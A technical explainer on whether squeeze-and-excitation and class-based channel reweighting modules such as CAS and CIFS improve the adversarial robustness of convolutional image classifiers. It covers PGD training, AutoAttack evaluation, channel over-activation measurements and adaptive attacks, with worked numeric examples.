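# Squeeze-and-Excitation and Channel Reweighting in Adversarially Trained Convolutional Networks

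## What are adversarial training and squeeze-and-excitation?

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through a series of filters, whose weights it learns from labelled examples. Small changes to the image, often too faint for a person to see, can make the network misclassify it. Adversarial training is the most common defence. At each training step, an algorithm perturbs the training images to raise the network's error, and the network then trains on the perturbed versions.

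Squeeze-and-excitation (SE) is a small module for convolutional networks. For every input, it computes a multiplier for each internal feature map and scales the map by it. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced SE in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) to improve ordinary accuracy, and won that year's ImageNet classification competition with networks built around it. Researchers disagree about whether such rescaling also makes an adversarially trained network harder to fool. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that plain SE lowered robustness on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, while a variant with an extra skip connection raised it. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that plain SE raised robustness on ImageNet, a far larger collection.

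### Channels and residual blocks

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over these grids. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights, sums the products over all incoming grids and writes the total into a new grid. Each filter produces one such grid, called a channel or feature map. A layer with 64 filters outputs 64 channels, and every filter in the next layer takes all 64 as input. High values in one corner of a channel mean that the filter's pattern, perhaps an edge or a patch of fur, occurs in that corner of the image.

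Most of the networks in this literature are residual networks, or ResNets. In each of their building blocks, a few convolutions compute a correction to the block's input, and a skip connection adds the input to that correction. A basic block has two 3×3 convolutions. A bottleneck block has three convolutions, of sizes 1×1, 3×3 and 1×1, and applies the 3×3 convolution to fewer channels to save computation. In the first stage of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network common in ImageNet work, each bottleneck block narrows its input to 64 channels, applies the 3×3 convolution and widens the result to 256. Robustness research on CIFAR has mostly used wide residual networks (WRNs), which consist of basic blocks with many channels. WRN-28-10, for example, is 28 layers deep and 10 times the standard width.

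### Training against an attacker

Robustness is defined relative to a limit on the attacker. In image work, this is usually an L-infinity bound, which limits the change to each pixel value to at most ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range. Peng and colleagues use the common limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Each CIFAR set has 50,000 training images of 32×32 pixels, in 10 or 100 classes. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and networks usually process them at 224×224. Because of these differences, robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack, is not comparable between the datasets.

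Without a defence the damage can be severe. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained an ordinary network on handwritten digits to 99.2% accuracy, and a single-step attack with a generous limit cut that to 6.4%. They stated the goal of a defence as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

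Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) and S for the set of allowed perturbations. E is the average over the data. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The trainer then looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average, which is the outer minimization.

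No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so adversarial training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of PGD is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The attack moves every value by a fixed amount α in that direction, and the projection Π then limits the total change from the original value to ε. If ε is eight levels, α is two, and the loss keeps rising with brightness, a pixel of value 100 goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and the projection keeps it at 108 after that. PGD-k means k such steps. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps from a random starting point within the limit, updating the weights on the perturbed images by ordinary gradient descent. Danskin's theorem implies that this update lowers the outer objective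 if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the adversarial loss fell steadily in practice.

Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Because the same network scores differently under each attack, a robust accuracy is hard to interpret unless the attack is named.

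TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that recurs in work on channel rescaling. Zhang, Xing and colleagues proposed it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). It splits the loss into a term for accuracy on the clean image and a term that penalises any difference between the predictions for the clean and the perturbed image. A weight, written 1/λ, sets the balance between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised this weight from 0.1 to 5 on a small ResNet, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

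Fast-AT shortens adversarial training. Training with k attack steps takes roughly k times as long as ordinary training, which is a serious obstacle on ImageNet. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, replaced these steps with one gradient-sign step from a random start. With the same speed-ups applied to both methods, their best single-step network reached 46.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 12 minutes of training, compared with 50.7% after 69 minutes for PGD-7. When they started from zero perturbation, or doubled the step size to 2ε, robust accuracy against PGD fell to 0%, a failure they call catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that the random start is not enough at larger perturbation limits. At ε = 16/255, Fast-AT gave 22.2% robust accuracy and PGD training gave 30.7%. Peng and colleagues used Fast-AT for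 their ImageNet experiments on individual components, including SE.

### Measuring robustness

PGD is also the most popular attack for testing, but it can make a defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this partly to PGD's fixed step size and partly to its usual loss, the cross-entropy. If a network multiplies all its class scores by a large constant, its answers stay the same, but the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD can no longer use it to find a perturbation. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their step size automatically, one of them with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores; FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that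 changes the answer; and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. The published TRADES network's robust accuracy fell from 56.4% to 53.1%. Another CIFAR-10 model had 79.7% robust accuracy under the cross-entropy attack alone, but only 40.2% under the full set of attacks. A module that multiplies feature maps could in principle alter the scale of the class scores too, so a gain that appears only under PGD is weak evidence for the module.

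AutoAttack is still a fixed test, and a defence may have weaknesses that no fixed test probes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences with adaptive attacks, although the original evaluations had already attempted such attacks. They concluded that the process could not be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) then introduced a tool that automates part of it by searching over reusable attack components. For 10 of 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack.

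The choice of training epoch (one full pass through the training images) matters as much as the choice of attack. In ordinary training, running longer rarely hurts. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images tends to peak soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then fall, while the training loss keeps decreasing. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. On CIFAR-10, their network's robust error under PGD-10 rose from 43.2% at its best epoch to 51.4% at the end of training. On ImageNet, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%, with large swings between the final epochs.

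This complicates comparisons between methods. Rice and colleagues showed that plain PGD training, stopped at its best epoch, matched the 43.4% robust error reported in the TRADES paper, and that TRADES's robust error rose to 50.6% when training ran to the end. Rice and colleagues picked the best epoch on the test set, which makes the best figures slightly optimistic, but much of the apparent algorithmic progress had come from when people stopped training. Robust overfitting can disappear with extra data, as it did on CIFAR-10 in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) once training included 500,000 additional images with machine-made labels. Without such data, comparing one network's best epoch with another's last can produce an eight-point gap unrelated to architecture.

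### The squeeze-and-excitation block

An SE block takes the C channels that part of a network produces and multiplies each by a number between 0 and 1, called the channel's gate. Hu and colleagues compute the gates in two stages.

The squeeze reduces each channel to its average. If u_c is channel c, with H rows and W columns, then

z_c = (1 / HW) · (sum of all values in u_c)

The result is a list z of C numbers that shows how strongly each filter responded over the whole image, but not where it responded.

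The excitation turns these averages into gates with a two-layer network:

s = sigmoid( W₂ · ReLU( W₁ · z ) )

The matrix W₁ maps the C averages to a shorter list of C/r numbers, where r is the reduction ratio. (Papers differ on which channel count they divide by r.) ReLU sets negative entries to zero. W₂ maps the short list back to C numbers, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), maps each one to a gate between 0 and 1. The sigmoid acts on each number separately, so the gates don't have to sum to a fixed total and several channels can have high gates at once.

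The last operation is the scaling, in which the block outputs s_c · u_c for every channel.

A small example has three channels of 2×2 values and a hidden layer with a single unit, where W₁ = (0.5, 1, −0.25) and W₂ = (2, 0, −2).

| Channel | Values | Mean z | Gate s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 3.52, 1.76, 0.88, 0.88 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 |
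| 3 | 3, 5, 4, 4 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.36, 0.60, 0.48, 0.48 |

The hidden unit receives 0.5·2 + 1·1 − 0.25·4 = 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. W₂ turns this into 2, 0 and −2, and the sigmoid gives gates of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. Channel 3 had the largest input values, but its gate scales them down to about 12% of their original size.

Suppose another image produces the same first two channels but doubles the mean of the third to 8. The hidden unit receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and all three gates become 0.50. The gate on channel 1 has dropped from 0.88 to 0.50 although channel 1 has not changed. The design is meant to make every gate depend on every channel, but this also makes its effect on robustness hard to guess. A gate might turn down a channel that a perturbation has inflated. But the perturbation also affects the gates, so an attacker might use them to turn down a channel that supported the correct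 class.

In a ResNet, Hu and colleagues put the squeeze-and-excitation block at the end of the convolutional branch, just before the skip connection adds the input back. The gates therefore scale only the branch's output and leave the skipped input unchanged. In a trained SE-ResNet-50, they compared the gates for images of goldfish, pugs, planes and cliffs. The gates were nearly the same for all four classes in early layers but differed by class in later ones. In part of the final stage, most gates were close to 1, so the block barely changed its input.

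An SE block has 2C²/r weights, leaving out bias terms, because W₁ has (C/r) × C entries and W₂ has C × (C/r). For C = 256 and r = 16, the hidden layer has 16 units and the block has 2 · 256² / 16 = 8,192 weights. The count grows with the square of C, so at the same r a block on 2,048 channels, as in the last stage of ResNet-50, has 524,288 weights. In total, SE blocks add about 2.5 million weights to ResNet-50's roughly 25 million, an increase of 10%, and more than half of the added weights are in the last three blocks.

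SE improved accuracy in ordinary training. On ImageNet, it cut ResNet-50's top-1 error (the share of images whose top-ranked label is wrong) from 24.80% to 23.29%, with almost no extra computation. The error of a 110-layer ResNet fell from 6.37% to 5.21% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.88% to 23.85% on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues report a gain for every architecture they tried on these three datasets.

### Why the comparison needs matched capacity

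If a network with added SE blocks has higher robust accuracy after adversarial training, the gain may come from the gates, from the additional weights, or from the better ordinary accuracy that SE is known to bring. The question for SE and related methods is whether input-dependent rescaling adds robustness beyond what the additional weights or the better ordinary accuracy would give.

Zhang and colleagues write robust error as the sum of natural error (the share of clean images that the network gets wrong) and boundary error (the share that it gets right but that an allowed perturbation can flip). If a module lowers natural error by two percentage points and leaves boundary error unchanged, robust accuracy rises by two points. This benefits users, but the module has not reduced the share of images on which an attacker can overturn a correct answer. Reporting both clean and robust accuracy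 is enough to show whether an improvement came from lower natural error or lower boundary error.

Extra weights are harder to discount, because size by itself increases robustness. Mądry and colleagues argued that keeping a whole neighbourhood of each image on the correct side of the decision boundary takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone, and so requires a larger network. In their experiments, the adversarial loss fell as capacity grew. Very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, though ordinary training worked at the same size. Peng and colleagues trained plain networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10. Under standard adversarial training, AutoAttack accuracy was 48.5% for a WRN with 37 million parameters and 50.2% for one with 267 million. With a million generated images added to the training set, the same two sizes reached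 61.7% and 65.0%. Their complete set of architectural changes, which includes SE, gained between one and three points on CIFAR in most comparisons, so a difference in size can affect accuracy as much as the architectural changes do.

Comparisons therefore need matched capacity, meaning that the networks with and without the module have about the same number of parameters. An experimenter can match them by widening the plain network or narrowing the convolutions of the one with SE. The size of the correction depends on the reduction ratio r. In ResNet-50, a ratio of 16 raises the total from 25.6 to 28.1 million parameters, and a ratio of 2 raises it to 45.7 million. Varying r therefore also changes the network's size unless another part of the network shrinks to compensate.

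Hu and colleagues ran one control of this kind, in ordinary training. They built a variant with the same 28.1 million parameters as SE-ResNet-50 but without the averaging step, so it computed its gates separately at each image position. ImageNet error was 23.30% for the plain network, 22.93% for this variant and 22.28% for SE. The variant achieved about a third of SE's improvement without the global average. This control tests only the squeeze, because the variant also multiplies channels by numbers that depend on the input. Testing the rescaling requires a comparison network with as many parameters but no gates. Both networks also need the same attack, the same rule for choosing the epoch, and more than one training run, because robust accuracy for the large CIFAR-10 networks of Huang and colleagues varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of up to 0.3 points.

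## What do adversarial perturbations do to a network's channels?

A module that rescales channels can counter an attack only if the attack changes the channels in a way the module can detect. Two papers from 2021 examined the last layer before the classifier, and both found that adversarial images activate many channels that matter little to the correct class or count against it. Both also found that adversarial training reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. It is much less clear that the remaining effect is why adversarially trained networks are still vulnerable.

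### Activation magnitude and frequency

The main measurements come from ResNet-18, whose last residual block outputs 512 channels. The network averages each channel over the image, as the squeeze step of an SE block does, and a final linear layer turns the 512 averages into class scores. This average is the channel's activation for that image. A channel's activation magnitude is its mean activation over a set of images, such as all test images of cats. Its activation frequency is the share of those images on which it is active, meaning its activation exceeds 1% of the largest activation among all channels. A channel that is weakly active on nearly every image can have a low magnitude and a high frequency.

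In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) compared channel activation magnitudes on natural CIFAR-10 test images and on adversarial versions made with PGD-20. After ordinary training, magnitudes were generally higher on the adversarial images in both ResNet-18 and VGG16, an older network without skip connections. Adversarial training narrowed this gap, mostly by lowering the magnitudes on adversarial images.

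Bai and colleagues also sorted ResNet-18's channels by how often natural images of a single class activated them. In the ordinarily trained network, adversarial images activated the channels more uniformly, with rarely activated channels becoming active much more often and the most frequently activated ones less often. Adversarial training brought the frequencies for natural and adversarial images close together, but adversarial images still activated a group of rarely used channels, roughly numbers 350 to 500 in the sorted order. Bai and colleagues call these channels redundant and consider them a weakness that adversarial training does not remove.

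They found a similar remaining gap on ImageNet. They compared two versions of ResNet-152, one adversarially trained, using 5,900 dog photographs and a 30-step PGD attack with a limit of 16/255. In the adversarially trained version, the frequencies for natural and adversarial images were closer, but still higher for adversarial images. The limit was four times the 4/255 common in ImageNet work, so the gap may be smaller under the usual attack.

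Two features of the method probably exaggerate the uniformity. First, the channels are sorted by how often they activate on natural images of one class. The natural curve therefore falls steadily by construction, and almost any other set of images would look flatter in the same order, including natural images of a different class. Second, the threshold scales with the largest activation. If the largest activation for an image is 4, the threshold is 0.04 and a channel at 0.03 counts as inactive. If a perturbation halves the largest activation and changes nothing else, the threshold drops to 0.02 and the same channel counts as active. Bai and colleagues saw the same general pattern with thresholds of 0.5% and 5%, but those thresholds also scale with the largest activation.

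### Channels that count for or against a class

Frequency alone doesn't show whether a channel helps or hurts the correct class, so *CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorts channels by their effect on the prediction. It defines a channel's relevance to a class as the gradient of the class score with respect to the channel's activation, or how fast the score changes as the activation grows. Channels with a gradient above zero are called positively relevant, and all others negatively relevant. In the layer before the classifier, this gradient is the channel's weight in the final linear layer.

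One ResNet-18 was trained normally and another against PGD-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. For each class, the 512 channels were ranked from largest weight to smallest, and their activation magnitude and frequency were plotted in that order, separately for natural and PGD-20 images. The normally trained network had 0% robust accuracy. Its positively relevant channels responded strongly and often to natural images, while adversarial images tended to amplify the negatively relevant ones. The adversarially trained network had 46.6% robust accuracy. On adversarial images, its positively relevant channels responded more strongly than those in the normally trained network, and its negatively relevant channels responded more weakly.

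The correction was incomplete, leaving around 150 channels, from about the 350th to the 512th in the ranking, much more active on adversarial images than on natural ones. Yan and colleagues call this over-activation. Since these channels have negative weights, the extra activity lowers the score of the true class. The channels had substantial activity. For airplanes, those ranked from 300 to 512 had magnitudes above a tenth of the largest channel's and were active on more than 40% of images.

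Some of this follows from how the class scores are calculated. They are weighted sums of the last layer's channel averages, so a successful attack must raise channels that favour another class over the true one, or lower channels that favour the true class. The measurements also show that these changes are spread over many channels and that some remain after adversarial training. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) reports a related effect in much simpler, fully connected networks. It measured how far two images activate the same pathways. Attacks increased the overlap between images of different classes, and the overlap was smaller in networks trained against PGD.

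### Why "automobile" and "cat" differ

Adversarial training doesn't protect all classes equally. In the same ResNet-18, robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 69.0% for "automobile" and 16.7% for "cat". Yan and colleagues found that the channels with the largest weights for "automobile" were usually also the most active. For "cat", the most active channels ranked between 26th and 125th by weight. These still support "cat", but less than the top 25 do. The researchers inferred that a network might become more robust if its channels' activations more closely matched their relevance to the class.

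The comparison is suggestive, but similarity between classes could also explain it. Cats resemble dogs, and Yan and colleagues note that such classes share features. A class that resembles another may be easy to attack because a small change is enough to make the network confuse the two, and its most active channels may have middling weights because they respond to both. Poor alignment and low robustness would then both result from the similarity, and improving the alignment might not improve robustness. The adversarial averages are also hard to compare because the network misclassified about five in six of the cat images in them (16.7% robust accuracy), but fewer than one in three of the automobile images. Separate averages for successful and failed attacks would show whether the channel patterns differ between the classes or only the misclassification rates do.

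Features shared between classes may even be worth keeping. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) traced which features a network relied on during adversarial training. Shared features were especially prominent at epoch 108, when robust accuracy peaked. During the robust overfitting that followed, the network relied more on features specific to one class. The paper attributes this overfitting partly to the loss of shared features. A module that favours the channels most specific to one class could also make a network rely more on class-specific features.

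### A three-channel example

Suppose a network uses three channels in its last layer to classify an image as "cat" or "dog". The channels' weights are 1, 0.5 and −1 for "cat", and −0.5, 0.5 and 1 for "dog". Channel 1 is positively relevant to "cat", and channel 3 is negatively relevant to it. Channel 2 is positively relevant to both classes but does not affect the prediction, because it adds the same amount to each score.

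A natural image of a cat produces channel averages of 3, 1 and 0.5. Its "cat" score is 1·3 + 0.5·1 − 1·0.5 = 3, and its "dog" score is −0.5·3 + 0.5·1 + 1·0.5 = −0.5. A perturbation then raises the average of channel 3 from 0.5 to 2.5 without changing the others. The "cat" score drops to 1 and the "dog" score rises to 1.5, so the prediction changes from "cat" to "dog".

| Case | Averages after any gate | "Cat" score | "Dog" score |
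|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 3, 1, 0.5 | 3.00 | −0.50 |
| Attack raises channel 3 | 3, 1, 2.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Same attack, channel 3 gated by 0.1 | 3, 1, 0.25 | 3.25 | −0.75 |
| New attack also lowers channel 1, same gate | 0.3, 1, 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| First attack, channel 1 gated by 0.1 | 0.3, 1, 2.5 | −1.70 | 2.85 |

A gate of 0.1 on channel 3 undoes the damage, as the third row shows. But an attacker who knows about the gate has little reason to keep perturbing channel 3. In the fourth row, the perturbation also cuts channel 1 from 3 to 0.3, and "dog" again scores highest by a small margin. Whether an attacker can do this depends on the earlier layers and the perturbation limit. If a change that large in channel 1 takes more than eight levels per pixel, the gate has made the network more robust.

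At test time a module has no access to the true label, so it has to estimate each channel's relevance from a prediction. In the last row, the attack has already changed that prediction to "dog", so channel 1 appears negatively relevant and the module suppresses the best evidence for "cat". The lead of "dog" grows from 0.5 to 4.55.

### From over-activation to robustness

Yan's doctoral thesis, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022), explains the finding causally, arguing that adversarial data mislead classifiers by over-activating negatively relevant channels and under-activating positively relevant ones. This is right for a fixed network and a fixed set of adversarial images, since the last layer's only input is the channel averages. It doesn't show that a network with those channels suppressed would resist a new attack. Suppressing channels changes the network,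 and a new attack would produce different images, so testing this requires rerunning the attack on the modified network.

Both groups turned their observations into modules. Channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), from Bai and colleagues, weights channels by their importance to the predicted class. CIFS, from Yan and colleagues, scales down channels that count against the most likely classes. CAS made the activation frequencies on natural and adversarial images much more alike, which Bai and colleagues took as a sign of robustness. But when Yan and colleagues attacked a CAS module directly with PGD-20, the network's robust accuracy was 45.3%, slightly below the plain network's 46.6%, so similar frequencies under one attack had not guaranteed robustness to another. Yan and colleagues also object that nobody had shown that the channels CAS suppresses are the over-activated ones. They list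 as a limitation of their own method that they can explain only intuitively why adjusting channels should help.

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. Their module, A3, learns a mask that marks some channels for each image, then rescales marked and unmarked channels by different amounts. After adversarially training a ResNet-18 with A3 on CIFAR-10, they replaced the rescaling with cruder operations. Keeping only the marked channels cut clean accuracy to 32.4%. Setting the marked channels to zero left it at 85.0%, almost the same as with no rescaling, so the network could do without them. Zeroing them didn't improve robustness, since AutoAttack accuracy was 46.6%, compared with 46.7% when all channels were untouched. This suggests that the dispensable channels weren't the main route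 for attacks. It is evidence against the idea that deleting such channels makes a network robust, though it doesn't quite test Yan and colleagues' 150 channels, because the mask doesn't select channels by the sign of their weights.

Gonçalves and colleagues also plotted the distribution of average activations in the last block. Without A3, natural and adversarial images gave similar distributions. This is compatible with over-activation, because a histogram shows how many channels are active at each level, but not which ones. In the network trained with A3, adversarial images produced an additional peak at low activations, even before the module rescaled the channels. Training with a module evidently changes how attacks affect the channels, so measurements on a plain network are a poor guide to what an attack will do to a network with the module.

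Strong activation isn't harmful in itself. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied the few activations that grow far larger than the rest late in ordinary training. In several architectures, including a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, these appeared together with greater robustness. In a small vision transformer, which uses attention instead of convolutions, zeroing the four largest activations reduced the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 39.8% to 21.9%. Zeroing four random activations reduced it only to 38.8%. These networks had no adversarial training and the activations aren't convolutional channels, so the result doesn't contradict Yan and colleagues. The random control is still worth copying, by zeroing the 150 over-activated channels in one copy of an adversarially trained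 network and 150 random channels in another, then generating new attacks against each.

A single channel may also be the wrong unit to measure. Networks can represent more features than they have channels by giving each feature a direction that runs across many channels, which is called superposition. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) looked for such features in ResNet18 on ImageNet using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned directions. In the last stage, natural images activated 126 features on average and PGD images activated 351. A single-step attack raised the average only to 128, so the increase depends on the attack. The increase under PGD resembles the channel results, but the remedy could be quite different.

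Gorton and Lewis could test causation only in toy models, where they controlled the amount of superposition. More superposition generally made these models more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18 they could vary robustness but not superposition, and they say they can't tell how much superposition contributes to that network's vulnerability. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) adds that adversarially trained models drop the features most sensitive to perturbation, and suggests this is because those features raise the adversarial loss and interfere with others. If convolutional networks behave the same way, a channel that is still over-activated after adversarial training may carry parts of several useful features, and a gate on that channel would scale all of them at once.

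## Does weighting channels by the predicted class add robustness?

CAS weights each channel by how strongly the channel supports one class. Bai and colleagues report that CAS raised robust accuracy under nearly every attack they tried, but Yan and colleagues found that it slightly lowered robust accuracy when they attacked the module itself.

### How CAS chooses its gates

A CAS module sits after one of the network's late layers. Like an SE block, it first averages each channel over the image. It then passes the averages to an auxiliary classifier, a single linear layer that learns to predict the image's class. This classifier has one weight per channel for each class. To compute the "cat" score, it multiplies each channel's average by that channel's "cat" weight and adds the results. CAS also uses these weights as gates, multiplying every value in a channel by that channel's weight.

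These gates don't pass through a sigmoid, so they can be negative or greater than 1. The image affects them only through the choice of column, so a CAS module on CIFAR-10 has only ten sets of gates, one for each class, whereas an SE block can compute different gates for every image.

In training, the module scales the features by the column of the true class. At test time it has no label, so it uses the column of the class the auxiliary classifier ranks highest. The later layers therefore never train on features scaled by the wrong column. If the auxiliary classifier mistakes a cat for a dog at test time, those layers receive features scaled by the "dog" column, which in training always came with the label "dog".

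The three-channel network from the previous section shows the effect. Suppose the auxiliary classifier and the final layer both have weights of 1, 0.5 and −1 for "cat" and −0.5, 0.5 and 1 for "dog". The natural cat image has channel averages of 3, 1 and 0.5, and the attack raises the third average to 2.5.

| Image | Column used | Gated averages | "Cat" score | "Dog" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | "Cat" | 3, 0.5, −0.5 | 3.75 | −1.75 |
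| Attacked, in training | "Cat" (true class) | 3, 0.5, −2.5 | 5.75 | −3.75 |
| Attacked, at test time | "Dog" (predicted class) | −1.5, 0.5, 2.5 | −3.75 | 3.50 |

The perturbation makes the network more confident in "cat" when the module uses the true column. With the predicted column, "dog" wins by 7.25, compared with 0.5 without the module. When both layers have the same weights, the score of the chosen class is a sum of squared weights times channel averages. The averages can't be negative after a ReLU, so the score can't be either. Training doesn't force the two sets of weights to be equal, but both layers learn to predict the same labels from the same channels. Bai and colleagues observe that a module near the output learns to make predictions very similar to those of the final layer.

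### The joint loss and the original results

The network and its CAS modules train together on one loss:

L = CE(final prediction, y) + (β/S) · [ sum over the S modules of CE(auxiliary prediction, y) ]

CE is the cross-entropy, y is the true label, and β sets the weight of the auxiliary classifiers. PGD perturbs the training images to increase this joint loss. At test time, Bai and colleagues also attacked the joint loss, which makes their attack adaptive, but they kept β at its training value.

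Their main experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Besides PGD-20 and AutoAttack, they used the C&W attack, which perturbs the image to reduce the margin between the true class's score and the highest other score. The table gives accuracy in percent for standard adversarial training, without and with CAS.

| Dataset and epoch | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
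|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, last | 84.27 → 86.79 | 46.50 → 48.88 | 48.97 → 53.33 | 41.90 → 44.74 |
| CIFAR-10, best | 84.20 → 86.72 | 52.01 → 54.40 | 50.97 → 62.72 | 46.58 → 47.40 |
| SVHN, last | 89.62 → 90.39 | 42.55 → 51.98 | 50.96 → 53.53 | not reported |
| SVHN, best | 91.41 → 92.69 | 53.07 → 54.78 | 50.38 → 54.13 | not reported |

On SVHN, CAS raised PGD-20 accuracy by 9.4 points at the last epoch but only 1.7 at the best. It also raised the best-epoch PGD-20 accuracy of a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 from 53.8% to 56.3%. Combined with TRADES, CAS raised ResNet-18's best-epoch accuracy from 53.1% to 57.2% under PGD-20, but only from 48.3% to 48.4% under AutoAttack.

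Network size can't explain these gains, because the auxiliary classifier after the last block of ResNet-18 has only 512 × 10 = 5,120 weights, in a network of about 11.2 million. Bai and colleagues also trained a version with the auxiliary classifier and the joint loss but no rescaling. Its PGD-20 accuracy was 44.2%, lower than the 46.5% of plain adversarial training, so the gain under this attack came from the rescaling. The gain also depended on the module's position. Placing the module after the second of the four blocks lowered clean accuracy to 71.9% and PGD-20 accuracy to 40.3%, probably because a linear classifier can't identify the class reliably from such early features.

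The C&W results seem to overstate the robustness that CAS adds. With MART, a variant of adversarial training that puts more weight on misclassified images, the best-epoch CAS network had 69.9% accuracy under C&W and 48.5% under AutoAttack. Without CAS, the figures were 50.3% and 47.1%. Bai and colleagues attribute the C&W gains to the wider margins between classes that CAS produces. But for at least a fifth of the test images, AutoAttack found a perturbation within the same limit where C&W had failed, so most of the apparent gain comes from C&W missing perturbations that exist.

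Results are similar under NAttack, which searches for perturbations using only the network's outputs. CAS raised accuracy under this attack from 45.1% to 83.3%, close to the clean accuracy of 86.8%, but the CAS network's accuracy under AutoAttack was only 44.7%. An attacker who sees only the final scores may learn little about how close the auxiliary classifier is to switching columns.

### Letting the attacker choose β

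An attacker has no reason to use the β chosen for training. Yan and colleagues therefore ran each attack with β set to 0, 0.1, 1, 2, 10, 100 and infinity, and took the lowest accuracy as the result. At β = 0, the attack targets only the final prediction. At infinity, it targets only the auxiliary predictions, and in that case they attacked the modules both together and one at a time. They divided the joint loss by 1 + β to keep it finite, which doesn't alter PGD's steps because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient.

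The table shows last-epoch results for a ResNet-18 with two CAS modules on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 86.73% with CAS and 84.56% without it.

| Network and target of the attack | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Without CAS | 46.62 | 44.72 |
| CAS, β = 0 | 88.45 | 88.24 |
| CAS, β = 0.1 | 61.36 | 62.40 |
| CAS, β = 1 | 52.86 | 56.02 |
| CAS, β = 2 | 49.76 | 50.62 |
| CAS, β = 10 | 47.47 | 47.70 |
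| CAS, β = 100 | 47.04 | 46.74 |
| CAS, both modules only | 47.06 | 46.55 |
| CAS, first module only | 45.29 | 43.22 |
| CAS, second module only | 87.87 | 87.72 |

At β = 2, CAS appears to add three points under PGD-20, about as much as Bai and colleagues reported. The advantage shrinks as the attack puts more weight on the modules. When the attack targets only the first module, CAS does 1.3 points worse, or 1.5 points worse under PGD-100.

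Two patterns in the table suggest that the final prediction supplies misleading gradients. At β = 0, the network is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, so the perturbations must have corrected some of its mistakes. For β between 0.1 and 10, 100 steps of PGD reduce accuracy less than 20 steps do, although more steps should normally strengthen the attack.

The choice of column probably explains both. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes which class the auxiliary classifier ranks first, so the gradient of the final loss is computed as if the column were fixed. In the three-channel example, with the "cat" column fixed, the final lead of "cat" grows with channels 1 and 3, so PGD on the final loss lowers both. If each falls by 0.5 on the natural image, the final lead of "cat" shrinks from 5.5 to 3.75, but its lead in the auxiliary classifier grows from 3.5 to 3.75, which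 makes the wrong column less likely to be chosen. An attack on the auxiliary classifier would instead raise channel 3, and once "dog" ranks first there, the gates reverse the final answer.

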